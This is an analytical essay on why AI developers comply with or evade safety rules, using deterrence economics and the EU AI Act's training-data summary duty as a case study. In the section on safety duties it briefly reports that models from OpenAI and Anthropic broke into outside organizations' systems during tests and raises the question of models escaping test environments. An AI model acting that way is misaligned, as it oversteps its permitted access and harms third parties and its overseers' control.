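# How compliance costs shape which AI developers follow safety rules

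## Why a developer might not follow a rule

AI safety rules are duties that governments place on the people and companies who build AI systems, or that these developers take on voluntarily. They include publishing information about a model, testing it for dangerous abilities and reporting accidents. Compliance cost is everything a developer gives up by following a rule: staff time, fees, testing, delay, and whatever it must reveal about its work.

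Many people think developers break AI safety rules mainly because small companies and developers of open-weight models (models whose trained parameters anyone can download and run) cannot afford to comply, and that hardly anyone refuses outright. If they are right, tougher enforcement would mostly drive small developers out, and governments should instead exempt them from some duties, set stricter duties for large developers than for small ones (tiered obligations), or subsidize compliance. If they are wrong, an exemption releases developers who could have complied and does nothing about those who would not.

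The rules mostly require developers to write documents, run tests and report incidents. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires every provider of a general-purpose AI model, meaning one that can do a wide range of tasks, to publish a summary of its training data, and requires most of them to keep technical documentation. Fewer developers have to run tests. Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models must evaluate them for serious risks, and the Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if training it took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Makers of "high-risk" systems also have testing, documentation and reporting duties. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists examples of these systems, including software that sorts job applications, scores exams or helps decide who gets credit. Both groups must report incidents, and California's 2025 law on frontier models,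 the most capable ones, also requires incident reports. Most other developers have few duties, since most AI systems pose limited or no risk.

### Five explanations

When a developer does not do what a rule requires, the explanation may be any of these:

1. It cannot afford to. The work would cost more than the model earns, or more than the developer has.
2. It does not know about the rule, or does not understand it.
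3. It arranges its affairs so that the rule does not apply. This is avoidance, and it is lawful. A developer might train a model with slightly less computing power than a legal threshold, or keep its revenue under a limit. Avoidance often leaves a trace that economists call bunching, an unusual number of firms just below the line.
4. It leaves the market. It may stop making models, or only stop offering them in one place.
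5. It knows the rule, could afford to follow it, and breaks it anyway. This is defiance. (Evasion is the wider word, for breaking a rule that applies to you, openly or not.)

Developers who avoid a rule or leave the market do not break the rule, so they are not counted as violators. This makes compliance rates easy to misread. A rate can rise from 60 to 90 percent because reluctant developers began to comply or because they left the market.

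### The decision rule

The standard account of why people break laws comes from economics. Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1974, first published in 1968) assumes that a person commits an offense when its expected utility exceeds that of using the same time and resources another way. In this theory, offenders differ from other people in their benefits and costs, not in their psychology. Becker meant it to cover tax evasion, white-collar crime and traffic violations as well as murder and robbery, so it extends easily to a company that skips a safety report.

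Suppose an offense brings in income Y, the chance of conviction is p, and the punishment is equivalent to losing an amount of money f. The expected utility of the offense is then

p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

where U is the satisfaction that a given amount of money brings. For a firm that cares only about the average outcome and is indifferent to risk, this reduces to Y − p × f. Now take a developer facing a safety rule. By breaking the rule it saves the compliance cost, C, and loses any benefits of complying, B, so its gain Y is C − B. Write F for the penalty. Breaking the rule pays if C − B is greater than p × F, which means the developer complies if

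C ≤ p × F + B

The probability p is the chance that a regulator both catches the developer and penalizes it. Anyone can check whether a company has published a required document, so detection is nearly certain and p depends almost entirely on whether the regulator imposes a penalty. A test run inside a laboratory is much harder to check.

The penalty F includes more than fines. An order to withdraw a model may cost a developer far more than the fine that comes with it, so Becker's method converts every punishment into its money equivalent. But a firm cannot pay more than it has, which limits how large F can be. A company with 200,000 euros in the bank would lose no more from a ten-million-euro fine than from a 200,000-euro fine.

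Only the product p × F matters to a firm indifferent to risk. Becker concluded that a government could cut detection, raise fines in proportion, and get the same deterrence for less money, because catching offenders is expensive and collecting a larger fine costs little more. Real offenders don't seem to behave this way. Becker cited estimates for seven kinds of felony in which the chance of conviction usually deterred people more than the severity of punishment did. Scholz (1997) reported that workplace safety improves after the US safety agency OSHA penalizes a plant, but that the size of the penalty makes little difference. A large maximum fine in the statute is therefore weak evidence that a rule has force, and a record of actual penalties is better evidence.

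The benefits B include customers' trust, easier sales to cautious corporate buyers, and a good reputation with regulators. Small firms may have less of this to protect. Louis Kriesberg studied the American steel trade during the Korean War and found that only the smaller, more marginal suppliers routinely charged above the prices the industry had agreed on. Established firms held back even though no agency enforced the agreement. *When Social Norms and Pressures Are Not Enough* (Thornton, Kagan and Gunningham, 2009) looks at diesel emissions in trucking, a highly competitive market with many small firms, and argues, as its title suggests, that concern for reputation is not enough there. So small firms may break more rules for a reason unrelated to their compliance costs.

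Allingham and Sandmo applied Becker's approach to tax in 1972. Their risk-averse taxpayer chooses how much income to declare without knowing whether an audit will come. If the tax rate is t, the chance of an audit is p, and the authorities charge a higher rate s on any undeclared income they find, then hiding at least a little income is worthwhile whenever p × s is less than t. With a 30 percent tax, a 60 percent penalty rate and a 5 percent chance of an audit, the expected penalty on a hidden euro is 3 cents and the tax saved is 30 cents. The model therefore predicts that nearly everyone will cheat a little. Many people don't, so the model is incomplete, and Sandmo's later review, *An Evasive Topic*, considers other accounts of taxpayers' preferences that might explain why some never start. Economists who study pollution have found the same puzzle, which they call the Harrington paradox,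 in firms that comply more than the expected penalties would predict.

The tax model captures degrees of compliance, which a yes-or-no rule misses. For example, a developer can publish a required summary but make it so vague that nobody learns anything from it.

The decision rule also compares only complying and breaking the rule, but a developer can avoid the rule or leave the market too. Let m be what the model earns before the rule is taken into account, and A the cost of rearranging the business to escape the rule. Complying leaves the developer with m − C + B, breaking the rule with m − p × F, avoidance with m − A, and leaving the market with zero. The developer picks the largest. "Cannot afford it" then means that m − C + B is below zero. One small company in that position will close, while another will carry on and hope that nobody notices. Many open-weight developers give their models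 away, so their m may be close to zero. In that case even a small C can tip the choice against complying, unless the developer cares about something other than money. This is the best argument I can construct for the common view, and it does not depend on the size of the company.

### Administrative and proprietary cost

Compliance cost has two parts, administrative and proprietary. Administrative cost is what a developer spends on paperwork, legal advice, testing and audits. Much of it is the same for small and large firms, because a lawyer takes about as long to read a law for either. Proprietary cost comes from revealing information to rivals, regulators or people who may sue. For example, a detailed summary of training data may show competitors which sources were worth using and give copyright holders the evidence they need for a lawsuit.

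Proprietary cost often grows with the firm, since a rich company is a better target for lawsuits and has more rivals watching it. But a start-up whose only asset is an unusual dataset could lose everything by describing it.

Three hypothetical companies must each spend 30,000 euros on administrative work for every model they release. This is a round number to keep the arithmetic simple, as estimates of the AI Act's real costs differ. Each company faces a 10 percent chance of a fine equal to 3 percent of its revenue if it doesn't comply, and gets no other benefit from complying. The proprietary cost is zero for the smallest company, 100,000 euros for the middle one and 50 million euros for the largest.

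| | Revenue €1 million | Revenue €100 million | Revenue €10 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Administrative cost | €30,000 | €30,000 | €30,000 |
| Share of revenue | 3% | 0.03% | 0.0003% |
| Expected penalty | €3,000 | €300,000 | €30 million |
| Choice with administrative cost only | Breaks the rule | Complies | Complies |
| Total cost with proprietary cost added | €30,000 | €130,000 | €50.03 million |
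| Choice with both costs | Breaks the rule | Complies | Breaks the rule |
| Choice if a subsidy covers the €30,000 | Complies | Complies | Breaks the rule |
| Choice if the chance of a fine doubles instead | Breaks the rule | Complies | Complies |

When the only cost is administrative, the smallest company breaks the rule and the others follow it, which matches the common view. The smallest company's burden also grows with each release, so ten models a year would take 30 percent of its revenue. When proprietary cost is added, the smallest and largest companies both break the rule, and each needs a different remedy. The subsidy gets the smallest company to comply but is too small to change the largest company's decision. Doubling the chance of a fine gets the largest company to comply but not the smallest, which faces an expected penalty of 6,000 euros against a compliance bill of 30,000.

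Much of this depends on the assumed fine. If the regulator could fine the smallest company 400,000 euros and collect it, the expected penalty would be 40,000 euros. Compliance would then be cheaper than breaking the rule, and the company would comply if the model earned enough to pay for it and leave if it didn't.

### Motives beyond the calculation

Robert Kagan and John Scholz, two American political scientists, thought calculation explained only some corporate rule-breaking. They interviewed inspectors and managers in industries such as oil refining, trucking and nursing homes, and in 1984 they described three types of firm. The "amoral calculator" complies only when doing so is profitable. The "political citizen" is generally willing to obey but may break a rule it considers unreasonable. The "organizationally incompetent" firm intends to comply but fails, because it doesn't know the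 law or can't control its own staff.

Each type needs different treatment: deterrence for the calculator, negotiation for the firm that objects on principle, and education for the incompetent one. Kagan and Scholz warned that an agency that treats every violator as the same type will make things worse with the others. They did not choose their firms systematically, so their interviews show that the types exist but give little evidence of how common each is. Still, one of their examples is hard to explain by costs alone. Three large refineries in the same California county had inspectors on site almost every day, but officials reported sharply different violation rates.

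The best-known test of these ideas on a single population is *Motivation for Compliance with Environmental Regulations* (Winter and May, 2001), which used survey data on Danish farmers subject to environmental rules. It tested calculated motives (costs, fines, the risk of detection), normative motives (a sense of duty), social motives (the opinion of others), awareness of the rules, and capacity to comply. Awareness played a critical role, and normative and social motives mattered as much as calculated ones. Inspectors' manner also had an unexpected effect. Some formality helped, up to a point, but coercion could backfire. Capacity, the factor closest to being unable to afford compliance, is not among the three findings the paper lists first.

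Winter and May (2015), in *Street-level Bureaucrats and Regulatory Deterrence*, found that frequent inspections and threats affect farmers' sense of risk differently depending on whether the farmers know the rules. People don't fear punishment for breaking a rule they have never heard of. Farmers also could not easily work out their real chance of detection, so they guessed it from how competent and fair the inspectors seemed. The p in the decision rule is therefore a guess, and often a rough one. May and Winter (1999), in *Regulatory enforcement and compliance*, found that the choices made by municipal agencies did more for compliance than the styles of individual inspectors.

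Telling people the rules only partly solves the problem. Winter and May (2002), in *Information, interesser og miljøregulering*, found that information helped Danish farmers comply, though less than the researchers had expected. Among Hong Kong-owned firms in China's Guangdong province, Yee, Tang and Lo found that those with less trouble understanding environmental rules adopted more environmental practices.

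A firm that breaks a rule doesn't necessarily lack the motives that lead other firms to comply. For *Symmetric and asymmetric motivations for compliance and violation*, Yan, van der Heijden and van Rooij interviewed 101 vegetable farmers in Hunan, China, and 31 local experts. They recorded whether each of eight motives was present and looked for the combinations that went with obeying or breaking two pesticide rules. Some motives worked in both directions, but fear of sanctions played a different part in decisions to comply than in decisions to violate. So even if developers who comply say they fear fines, those who don't comply may fear them too.

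In the same interviews, 13 percent of the farmers admitted to using banned types of pesticide, and 59 percent admitted to harvesting too soon after spraying. These farmers had the same farms and money under both rules, so whether someone can afford to comply depends on the particular rule. A company that skips one AI duty may follow another without trouble.

None of these studies is about AI. Farm inspectors can look at a field, whereas AI regulators mostly read documents, and a model developer is more likely than a farmer to employ a lawyer. The Danish and Chinese findings are good reasons to take ignorance and principle seriously as explanations, but we can't estimate from them how common either is among AI companies.

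### What each explanation predicts

The explanations make different predictions about which sizes of firm fail to comply, what happens when an enforcement date arrives, and what happens when a government offers a compliance subsidy. A compliance subsidy is public money, tools, testing or advice that makes a rule cheaper to follow without removing the duty to follow it.

| Explanation | Size of firm | New enforcement date | Subsidy |
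|---|---|---|---|
| Cannot afford it | Small firms fail most, along with developers who earn little from their models | Little new compliance; some firms leave | Compliance rises |
| Does not know or understand it | Mostly small and new firms | Compliance rises if the date gets publicity | Advice and templates help; money alone does little |
| Avoidance | Firms gather just below a threshold | Firms rearrange themselves before the date | Less avoidance, if the cost is administrative |
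| Leaves the market | Firms of any size that earn little in that market | Departures cluster around the date | Fewer departures, if the cost is administrative |
| Defiance | Any size; large firms if the cost is proprietary | Compliance jumps, if firms believe in the penalty | Little change if the cost is proprietary |

Firm size is the easiest of these factors to observe but the least informative. When small firms fail to comply, the reason could equally be lack of money, ignorance of the rule, little reputation to lose or a low chance of detection. Noncompliance by large firms is more informative. If companies with billions in revenue skip a duty that costs them tens of thousands of euros, administrative cost cannot be the reason.

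Subsidies have a similar weakness as a test. A small firm that could have paid but preferred not to will also start complying once somebody else pays, so a successful subsidy does not prove that anyone was unable to comply. A subsidy can, however, separate the cost of paperwork from the proprietary cost of revealing sensitive information. Free templates and testing remove the paperwork but not the proprietary cost. If developers take the free help and still leave out the sensitive parts, proprietary cost is the likelier cause.

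A rule's enforcement date helps distinguish developers that cannot afford to comply from those that choose not to. Once the date passes, a firm that was waiting to see whether anyone would check has a strong reason to comply, while a firm without the money still can't. Chester Bowles, who ran American price controls during the Second World War, guessed that 20 percent of people obey any regulation automatically, 5 percent try to evade it, and the other 75 percent go along as long as the 5 percent get caught. If AI developers are similar, many of those who ignore a rule before its enforcement date are in the 75 percent and would comply if evaders were caught.

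A rise in compliance around a deadline could come from fear of fines or from a better understanding of the rule, because regulators tend to issue guidance at about the same time. The European Commission, for example, runs a service desk that answers questions about the AI Act and a voluntary scheme, the AI Pact, that invites companies to comply early. If the firms that respond are large, that suggests fear of fines, because a company with a large legal department probably understood the rule already.

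## Europe's training-data summaries: who published and who did not

The EU requires nearly every maker of a general-purpose model, from Google to university projects, to publish a summary of the model's training data, and anyone can check who has done so. For the first year the European Commission could not fine developers for ignoring the rule, so we can compare what they did then with what they did once they risked a large fine.

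### What developers must publish

Article 53(1)(d) of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their training content, using a template from the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these providers. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) describes the template as a six-page Word document. The AI Office released it on 24 July 2025, nine days before the duty began.

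The template has three sections. In the first, the provider identifies itself and the model and gives the kinds and rough amounts of data it used. According to Maynard's *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal*, providers can choose from only three sizes for text: under 1 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), 1 billion to 10 trillion, and more than 10 trillion. The second section lists the sources, such as public datasets, private datasets, web pages the provider scraped, data from its own users, and synthetic data. The third covers how the provider respected copyright holders' wishes and removed illegal content.

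Web scraping is the most sensitive part of the summary. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says a provider must name its crawlers (the programs that collect web pages), give the period of collection, and list the top 10 percent of the domains it scraped. Small and medium-sized companies list the top 5 percent or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. These details are meant to help copyright holders and others find out whether a provider used their work.

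Reuters' *EU's new AI rules ignite battle over data transparency* (2024) described training data as one of the industry's most closely guarded secrets. To protect trade secrets, the Commission's template requires less detail about some kinds of source than others. Open Future, a European think tank, had wanted exact figures for the size and make-up of each dataset, and in *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* it criticizes the AI Office for settling for broad ranges. The Commission had therefore reduced the rule's proprietary cost before anyone had to follow it.

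The duty also applies to developers who release their models under free and open-source licenses, though the Act exempts them from some other duties. Providers must publish the summary by the day of release for any model new to the EU market since 2 August 2025. Providers of models already on the market before that date have until 2 August 2027, and they may leave gaps if they explain why the information is unavailable or too burdensome to retrieve.

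Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher, with some relief for smaller companies. For any company with a turnover below 500 million euros, the higher figure is 15 million euros.

### How researchers find and grade the summaries

Maynard, who collects the summaries into a dataset, notes that nobody keeps an official register of them. Developers publish wherever they like, and one summary turned up in the source code of an interactive web page. The fullest count is the AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a public tracker by researchers at Trinity College Dublin who worked with Maximilian Gahntz of Mozilla. The researchers, who search by hand, found the pages with Google's, Anthropic's and Mistral's summaries almost by accident. They found OpenAI's on a general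 help page about the AI Act, separate from its model documentation.

The AI Accountability Lab's *Methodology* sets out 242 questions for each summary and gives two grades. The transparency grade measures how clear, complete, consistent and correct the information is. The usefulness grade measures whether people can find the document and understand it well enough to act on it. Each question has a weight from 1 to 25, so leaving out the provider's name (weight 5) lowers the score more than misformatting a date (weight 1). The lab adds up the weighted points and divides by the maximum. A score of 95 percent earns an A+, 80 a B+, 60 a C+ ("adequate"), 50 a C ("marginal") and 40 a D+ ("inadequate").

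The lab chose the weights itself, and it assumes that what a developer writes is true unless the document contradicts itself. A summary can therefore get a high grade for being full and clear even if it is false. The grades have no legal force, so a C does not establish that a developer has broken the law. The AI Office has not published grades of its own.

The AI Accountability Lab knew of five training-data summaries on 12 January 2026. Its *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) lists 39 as of 7 August, five days after fines became possible. By early December the lab knew of 80, but could find none for another 46 models that it thinks should have one.

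These totals slightly overstate compliance. The 80 summaries come from 28 developers, and Microsoft alone published 20 of them. Some of Microsoft's cover 2023 models, such as Phi-1 and Phi-2, that did not need a summary until August 2027. The share of models tracked by the lab that had summaries fell slightly, from 66 percent in August (39 of 59) to 63 percent in December (80 of 126). The two figures aren't quite comparable, because the lab said in August that it meant to start counting some close variants as separate models. Still, there is no sign that the gap closed after enforcement began.

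### Who did well and who did badly

The lab had graded 64 summaries by early December, and the table groups them by type of developer. The last column counts the models that the lab lists as lacking a summary.

| Type of developer | Graded summaries | Transparency | Usefulness | Models without a summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open and public projects (Pleias, Swiss AI Initiative, OpenLLM France, Hugging Face, SpeakLeash, Poland's digital ministry) | 9 | B+ to A+ | C+ to A+ | 0 |
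| Other AI companies (Mistral, Cohere, Bria AI, Black Forest Labs, Aleph Alpha, Almawave, Writer and others) | 14 | D to A+ | D+ to A+ | 15 |
| OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta | 19 | C to C+ | D+ to C | 24 |
| Other large companies (Microsoft, Amazon, NVIDIA, Adobe, xAI, IBM and others) | 15 | D to B | F to B+ | 7 |
| Chinese developers (MiniMax, Tencent, ByteDance, DeepSeek) | 7 | D+ to C+ | D to C | None listed |

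The best summaries come from small open projects. Pleias, a French company that trains on openly licensed text, was the only developer to get an A+ for both transparency and usefulness. The Swiss AI Initiative, a university-led project, and OpenLLM France each got an A for transparency and an A+ for usefulness on their first models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all got a C or C+ for transparency and mostly D+ for usefulness.

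Not all small developers wrote good summaries. Midjourney, the image-generation company, got a D and a D+, and Mistral's five graded summaries all got a C on both counts. But nothing in the table fits the idea that the largest developers comply and the smallest cannot.

The missing models also come mostly from developers that have shown they can fill in the form. Google has 14 of the 46, Anthropic 6 and OpenAI 4, together just over half. Another 12 belong to companies such as Black Forest Labs, Cohere and Mistral that have published a summary for some other model, so these developers account for 36 in all. Only IBM, ServiceNow, Almawave and Writer have no summary at all. IBM and ServiceNow are large, so the developers most likely to have found compliance too expensive are Almawave, an Italian company, and Writer, an American one that sells AI to businesses. They have five models between them,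 and we don't know whether the reason was money, ignorance of the rule or something else.

Anthropic's six missing summaries are all for Claude models numbered 4.1 to 4.6, and every later Claude model on the company's lists has one. Black Forest Labs has a summary for its image model FLUX.3 but none for four versions of FLUX.2. Both companies seem to have started with new releases and not gone back to write summaries for older models.

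### What moved the large companies

In December 2025, four months after the duty to publish summaries began, Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) compared what OpenAI, Google and Mistral had published about the training data of GPT-5, Gemini 3 and Mistral's 3-series. OpenAI had published a single sentence, and Google and Mistral a short paragraph each. None had used the template, although all three had acknowledged the duty by signing the EU's voluntary code of practice.

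The five summaries that existed in January were mostly from small open developers. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, reported that only Microsoft's failed. In March they still could not find one from OpenAI, Google or xAI. Later that month, an AI Office official said that some smaller providers had been forthcoming while larger ones hesitated to share information, including through the data summary (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*). The official was trying to prod the large companies, but the remark is consistent with the tracker's findings.

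The large companies then began to publish summaries. Some time before August, Maynard counted eleven models with summaries from seven developers, including Google, Meta and OpenAI but not Anthropic, Mistral or xAI. By 7 August, Anthropic, Mistral and xAI had also published summaries.

Neither their finances nor the template had changed much in those months, but the Commission was about to gain the power to fine them. In the decision rule, the expected penalty, p × F, had been zero for the first year because a fine was impossible. For a company with a turnover of 10 billion euros, the maximum fine is 300 million euros, so even a 1 percent chance of paying it has an expected cost of 3 million euros, far more than it should cost to fill in a six-page form. Ignorance is also an unlikely explanation, since small teams had worked out how to use the same template.

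The dates alone don't prove that the threat of fines was the cause. The press began covering the missing summaries in March, so some companies may have worried more about bad publicity. Either way, the cost of the paperwork is a poor explanation for the delay.

Maynard thinks that whether a developer had published a summary mostly depended on whether it had released a model recently, since older models have until August 2027, and not on whether it was willing to comply. This is true of some models, so a missing summary isn't always a violation. But it doesn't explain the cases that matter most here. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, five days after the duty began, and Gemini 3 came out that November. Anthropic's Fable 5, Maynard's own example of a flagship model without a summary, came out in 2026. The tracker's count of missing summaries also excludes models with the 2027 deadline.

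Open Future suggests that the companies were playing a game of chicken, each waiting for another to publish the first complete summary. That would explain why several published at around the same time. The explanation is incomplete, though, because small projects had published complete summaries by January and the large companies took months to follow, so they must have been waiting for a rival of their own size. Waiting would also have been a much worse strategy if companies had faced fines for lateness from the start.

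There is better evidence for fear of copyright suits. In August the lab noted that no developer had listed the websites it crawled, although the template requires it. Most had used Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages, without giving the version, so outsiders could not look up which pages it contained. Some, including Mistral, had not named their crawlers, so website owners could not tell which ones to block. The lab found that no summary mentioned a data source that is now the subject of a lawsuit over AI training. Reddit, for example, sued Anthropic in 2025 for allegedly scraping its users' comments, and Anthropic's summary gave no information about scraped domains.

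A developer presumably knows its own crawler's name and could disclose it with little effort. The missing details are easy to provide but useful to someone preparing a lawsuit, which points to proprietary cost as the obstacle. MLex's *EU's core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion* reports uncertainty about the scope of the 10 percent rule. That may be an innocent reason for some of the gaps, but it doesn't explain the missing crawler names.

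Open Future thinks the summaries would reveal no real trade secrets, because the big developers all train on whatever public data they can get, which is more or less the same data. If so, legal exposure is a more plausible worry than competition, because copyright holders and the public could still learn a lot from a full summary.

A vague summary may be the cheapest choice. As an invented example, suppose a company with a turnover of 10 billion euros expects a full summary to add 50 million euros to its legal bills. If it publishes nothing, it faces a 10 percent chance of a 300-million-euro fine, or 30 million on average. If it publishes something vague, the chance of a fine might drop to 2 percent, for an average cost of 6 million. A company in roughly this position would publish a document and leave out the parts that might hurt it. OpenAI's record fits this pattern, since its six graded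 summaries, from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6 Astra, all got a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, with no improvement as enforcement arrived.

Large companies also release more models, so we would expect them to have more missing summaries. That explains some of the raw numbers but not the differences between companies. By the lab's count, Microsoft has summaries for 20 models and is missing one, Google has 2 and is missing 14, and Meta has 3 and is missing none. Google's record may look worse than it is, because the company publishes one document for a whole family of models and may believe that this covers some of the 14. The Commission allows a shared summary only where the content for each model would be identical, so a summary for a text model seems unlikely to cover Google's video generator Veo 3.1 or its robotics models, which are also on the list.

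The last rival explanation concerns the small projects. Many of the top scorers have public funding, use only public data, or both. Maynard found that Apertus (the Swiss model), Bielik (from the Polish group SpeakLeash) and Hugging Face's SmolLM3 had all ticked "no" for data they crawled themselves, commercially licensed data and user data. These projects have fewer sources to describe, and their summaries contain little that a plaintiff would not already know. Openness also helps them attract users and funding, so they have a large B in the decision rule.

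The difficulty of publishing a training-data summary may depend more on having clean data than on the size of the team. Bria AI and Adobe both market their image models as trained on licensed pictures. Bria's two graded summaries got an A+ for usefulness, and Adobe's B+ was the best usefulness grade of any large company. Blankvoort and colleagues argue that if small teams can publish a summary without being overburdened, well-funded labs can too. This is persuasive about the labs' budgets, but the grades don't measure how many hours a summary took, and a small start-up with an unusual private dataset might find the job much harder than the Swiss universities did.

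The large companies' delay had little to do with affordability. The evidence best fits the explanation that they could have complied at any time, waited until a penalty was possible, and then disclosed as little as they thought was safe. The evidence on small developers is weaker. Some clearly can comply, but the tracker mostly covers models prominent enough for researchers to look for. A small developer that has never heard of Article 53 will probably not appear on either list.

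### Chinese developers

In early August the lab could find a summary from only one Chinese developer, MiniMax. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent, Xiaomi, Huawei and Moonshot had all recently released models without one. Moonshot's Kimi K3 was reportedly comparable with the larger American models. By December, Tencent, ByteDance and DeepSeek had also published summaries, which account for 6 of the 41 that the lab added after 7 August. Their transparency grades are low, from D+ to C+, but not much lower than those of the big American developers.

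The Chinese developers Moonshot, Alibaba, Baidu, Xiaomi and Huawei still have no entry on the list of summaries. The list of missing summaries includes no Chinese models, so its count of 46 is probably too low.

The newly published summaries may be a response to enforcement. Chinese companies could read about the new powers in their own press. On 13 August, Gao (2026) wrote in the business outlet Yicai, in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, that the rules also cover providers outside the EU that supply its market. Less than two weeks later, the Commission sent its first formal questions to companies in the US, Europe and Asia, according to Borak (2026) in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. We can't tell whether the Chinese companies that published summaries had received any of these questions.

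Tencent and ByteDance are rich, so the cost of paperwork is unlikely to explain their lateness. They may simply have paid little attention to a European rule that nobody was enforcing. The Commission also has less leverage over a company with few assets or customers in Europe. It can order a model off the market, but that wouldn't remove copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. All this lowers p × F for some Chinese developers and might help explain why others still haven't published, but there is no direct evidence of their reasons.

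### Enforcement so far

The AI Office now has four main powers over providers of general-purpose models. It can demand documents, run its own evaluations of a model, request corrective measures and impose fines. Martino Lena's *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (2026) lists the first three. Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026) adds that the Commission can restrict access to a model.

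Days before the enforcement powers took effect, the evaluation unit had 36 staff, according to Stan (2026), *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. That is about one person for each company it later questioned.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, describes the office's approach before then as very cooperative in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of the most powerful models got extra questions about their safety duties. The office also opened channels for complaints from the public and for reports from whistleblowers and companies that build on other people's models.

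The European Commission asked more than 30 companies to explain how they follow the EU's copyright rules. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said the Commission had contacted developers who had not published the training-data form or had not answered informal questions. A company that ignores the request gets another, and then risks a fine if it still does not answer. The Commission has not named the recipients. AFP's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) describes the requests as a preliminary step before any formal investigation.

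By early December, the public record showed questions but no fines over a summary. The lack of fines tells us little about whether any will come, because the rules for imposing them took effect only on 10 August. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* describes several steps before a fine, including a chance for the company to see the file and reply to preliminary findings. A case that began in August is unlikely to have finished by December.

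Nobody has yet paid a fine over a summary, so enforcement can have influenced companies only as a threat. Companies may now be trying to learn how strict the AI Office will be. If it accepts the vague summaries, others will have no reason to write better ones, and the small projects will have done more work than necessary. A single decision that a summary without a list of domains breaks the law would probably change more documents than another round of questions, because the large companies have already shown they can produce a document when they have to.

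### How far this carries over to safety duties

Publishing a training-data summary is a transparency duty that was not intended to make models safer, and it differs from safety testing in ways that affect compliance.

Outsiders can spot a missing summary far more easily than a missing safety test. Martino Lena points out that a safety claim depends on decisions inside the company, such as what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and that providers don't have to disclose these as decisions. Data disclosures have similar limits. Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, argues that a list of a dataset's contents leaves out the practices, standards and reasons behind it.

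The scope of the summary duty is fairly clear, while the scope of some safety duties is in dispute. After AI models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into outside organizations' systems during tests, the Commission began asking both companies about the incidents. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act covers models that escape a test environment. According to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026), the Commission was still asking for details in November, including how many incidents there had been and what the companies had changed. The same newsletter reports that several civil-society groups wrote an open letter to EU leaders. They want the EU to be able to check companies' claims because the most demanding duties rest on what providers declare about themselves.

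These differences suggest that large companies would be slower to follow an unenforced safety duty than they were to publish a summary. If they ignored a cheap, public duty when they could not be fined, it is hard to be confident that they would follow an expensive, private one. But safety testing doesn't produce evidence for copyright holders, and a company has its own reasons to find out whether its model is dangerous before customers do. Testing can also cost far more than filling in a six-page form, so affordability could matter for testing even though it doesn't for summaries, at least for developers with less money than Google.

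## Small open-weight developers on Hugging Face

The tracker of training-data summaries mostly covers developers that researchers have already heard of. Far more people publish models on Hugging Face, a website where anyone can upload a model for others to download. Many are hobbyists, students or tiny companies without a lawyer, the kind of developers people usually have in mind when they blame noncompliance on cost. But very few of them have any duties as model developers under the AI Act, so it is necessary to establish whom the Act covers before asking whether cost explains noncompliance.

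*Studying AI Act Mentions* (Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold, 2026) counted 3.03 million public models on Hugging Face in early September 2026. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) covers about 2 million. The site also hosts a million datasets and 1.5 million "Spaces", small web applications that often demonstrate a model. A model's owner can describe it on a page called a model card, but a third of the models have no card.

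Most of these models probably get little use. According to *Beyond Visibility and Technical Reuse* (2026), only 57,414 models, or 2.24 percent, were linked to any Space, and a tenth of those models accounted for 80 percent of the links. People also download models and run them privately, which these figures don't count.

### The 10^23 criterion

The Act's duties for model developers fall on providers of general-purpose models. It defines these as models that display "significant generality" and can do a wide range of tasks, but it sets no numerical threshold. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model probably counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 arithmetic operations (FLOP) and it can generate text, speech, images from text or video from text.

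The Commission calls this criterion indicative, so it has exceptions in both directions. A model that can only transcribe speech doesn't meet the definition even if it was trained with 10^24 FLOP, and an unusually versatile model below the threshold could meet it. The Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines, though they don't bind developers and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

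A developer can estimate the training compute of a typical language model with a short formula:

training compute ≈ 6 × P × D

Training compute is estimated as 6 × P × D, where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training run. The 6 comes from roughly two operations per parameter to process each token and four more to work out how the parameters should change. Parameter count alone doesn't determine whether a model exceeds the 10^23 threshold. Among the European Commission's examples, a model with 600 million parameters exceeds it, at 1.3 × 10^23, because its developer trained it on 36 trillion tokens. Another, with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens, is below it at 7.5 × 10^22. The Commission first proposed a lower threshold but raised it because the example models under 10^23 came from academic groups and research nonprofits, which it considered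 unrepresentative of the models the Act should cover.

The Stack, a technology news site, reported that the research group Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and another 126 that might have been. Even if all 327 were on Hugging Face, they would make up about one in 9,000 models there. Epoch surely missed some obscure ones, but its count would have to be nearly a hundred times too low for covered models to make up 1 percent of the site.

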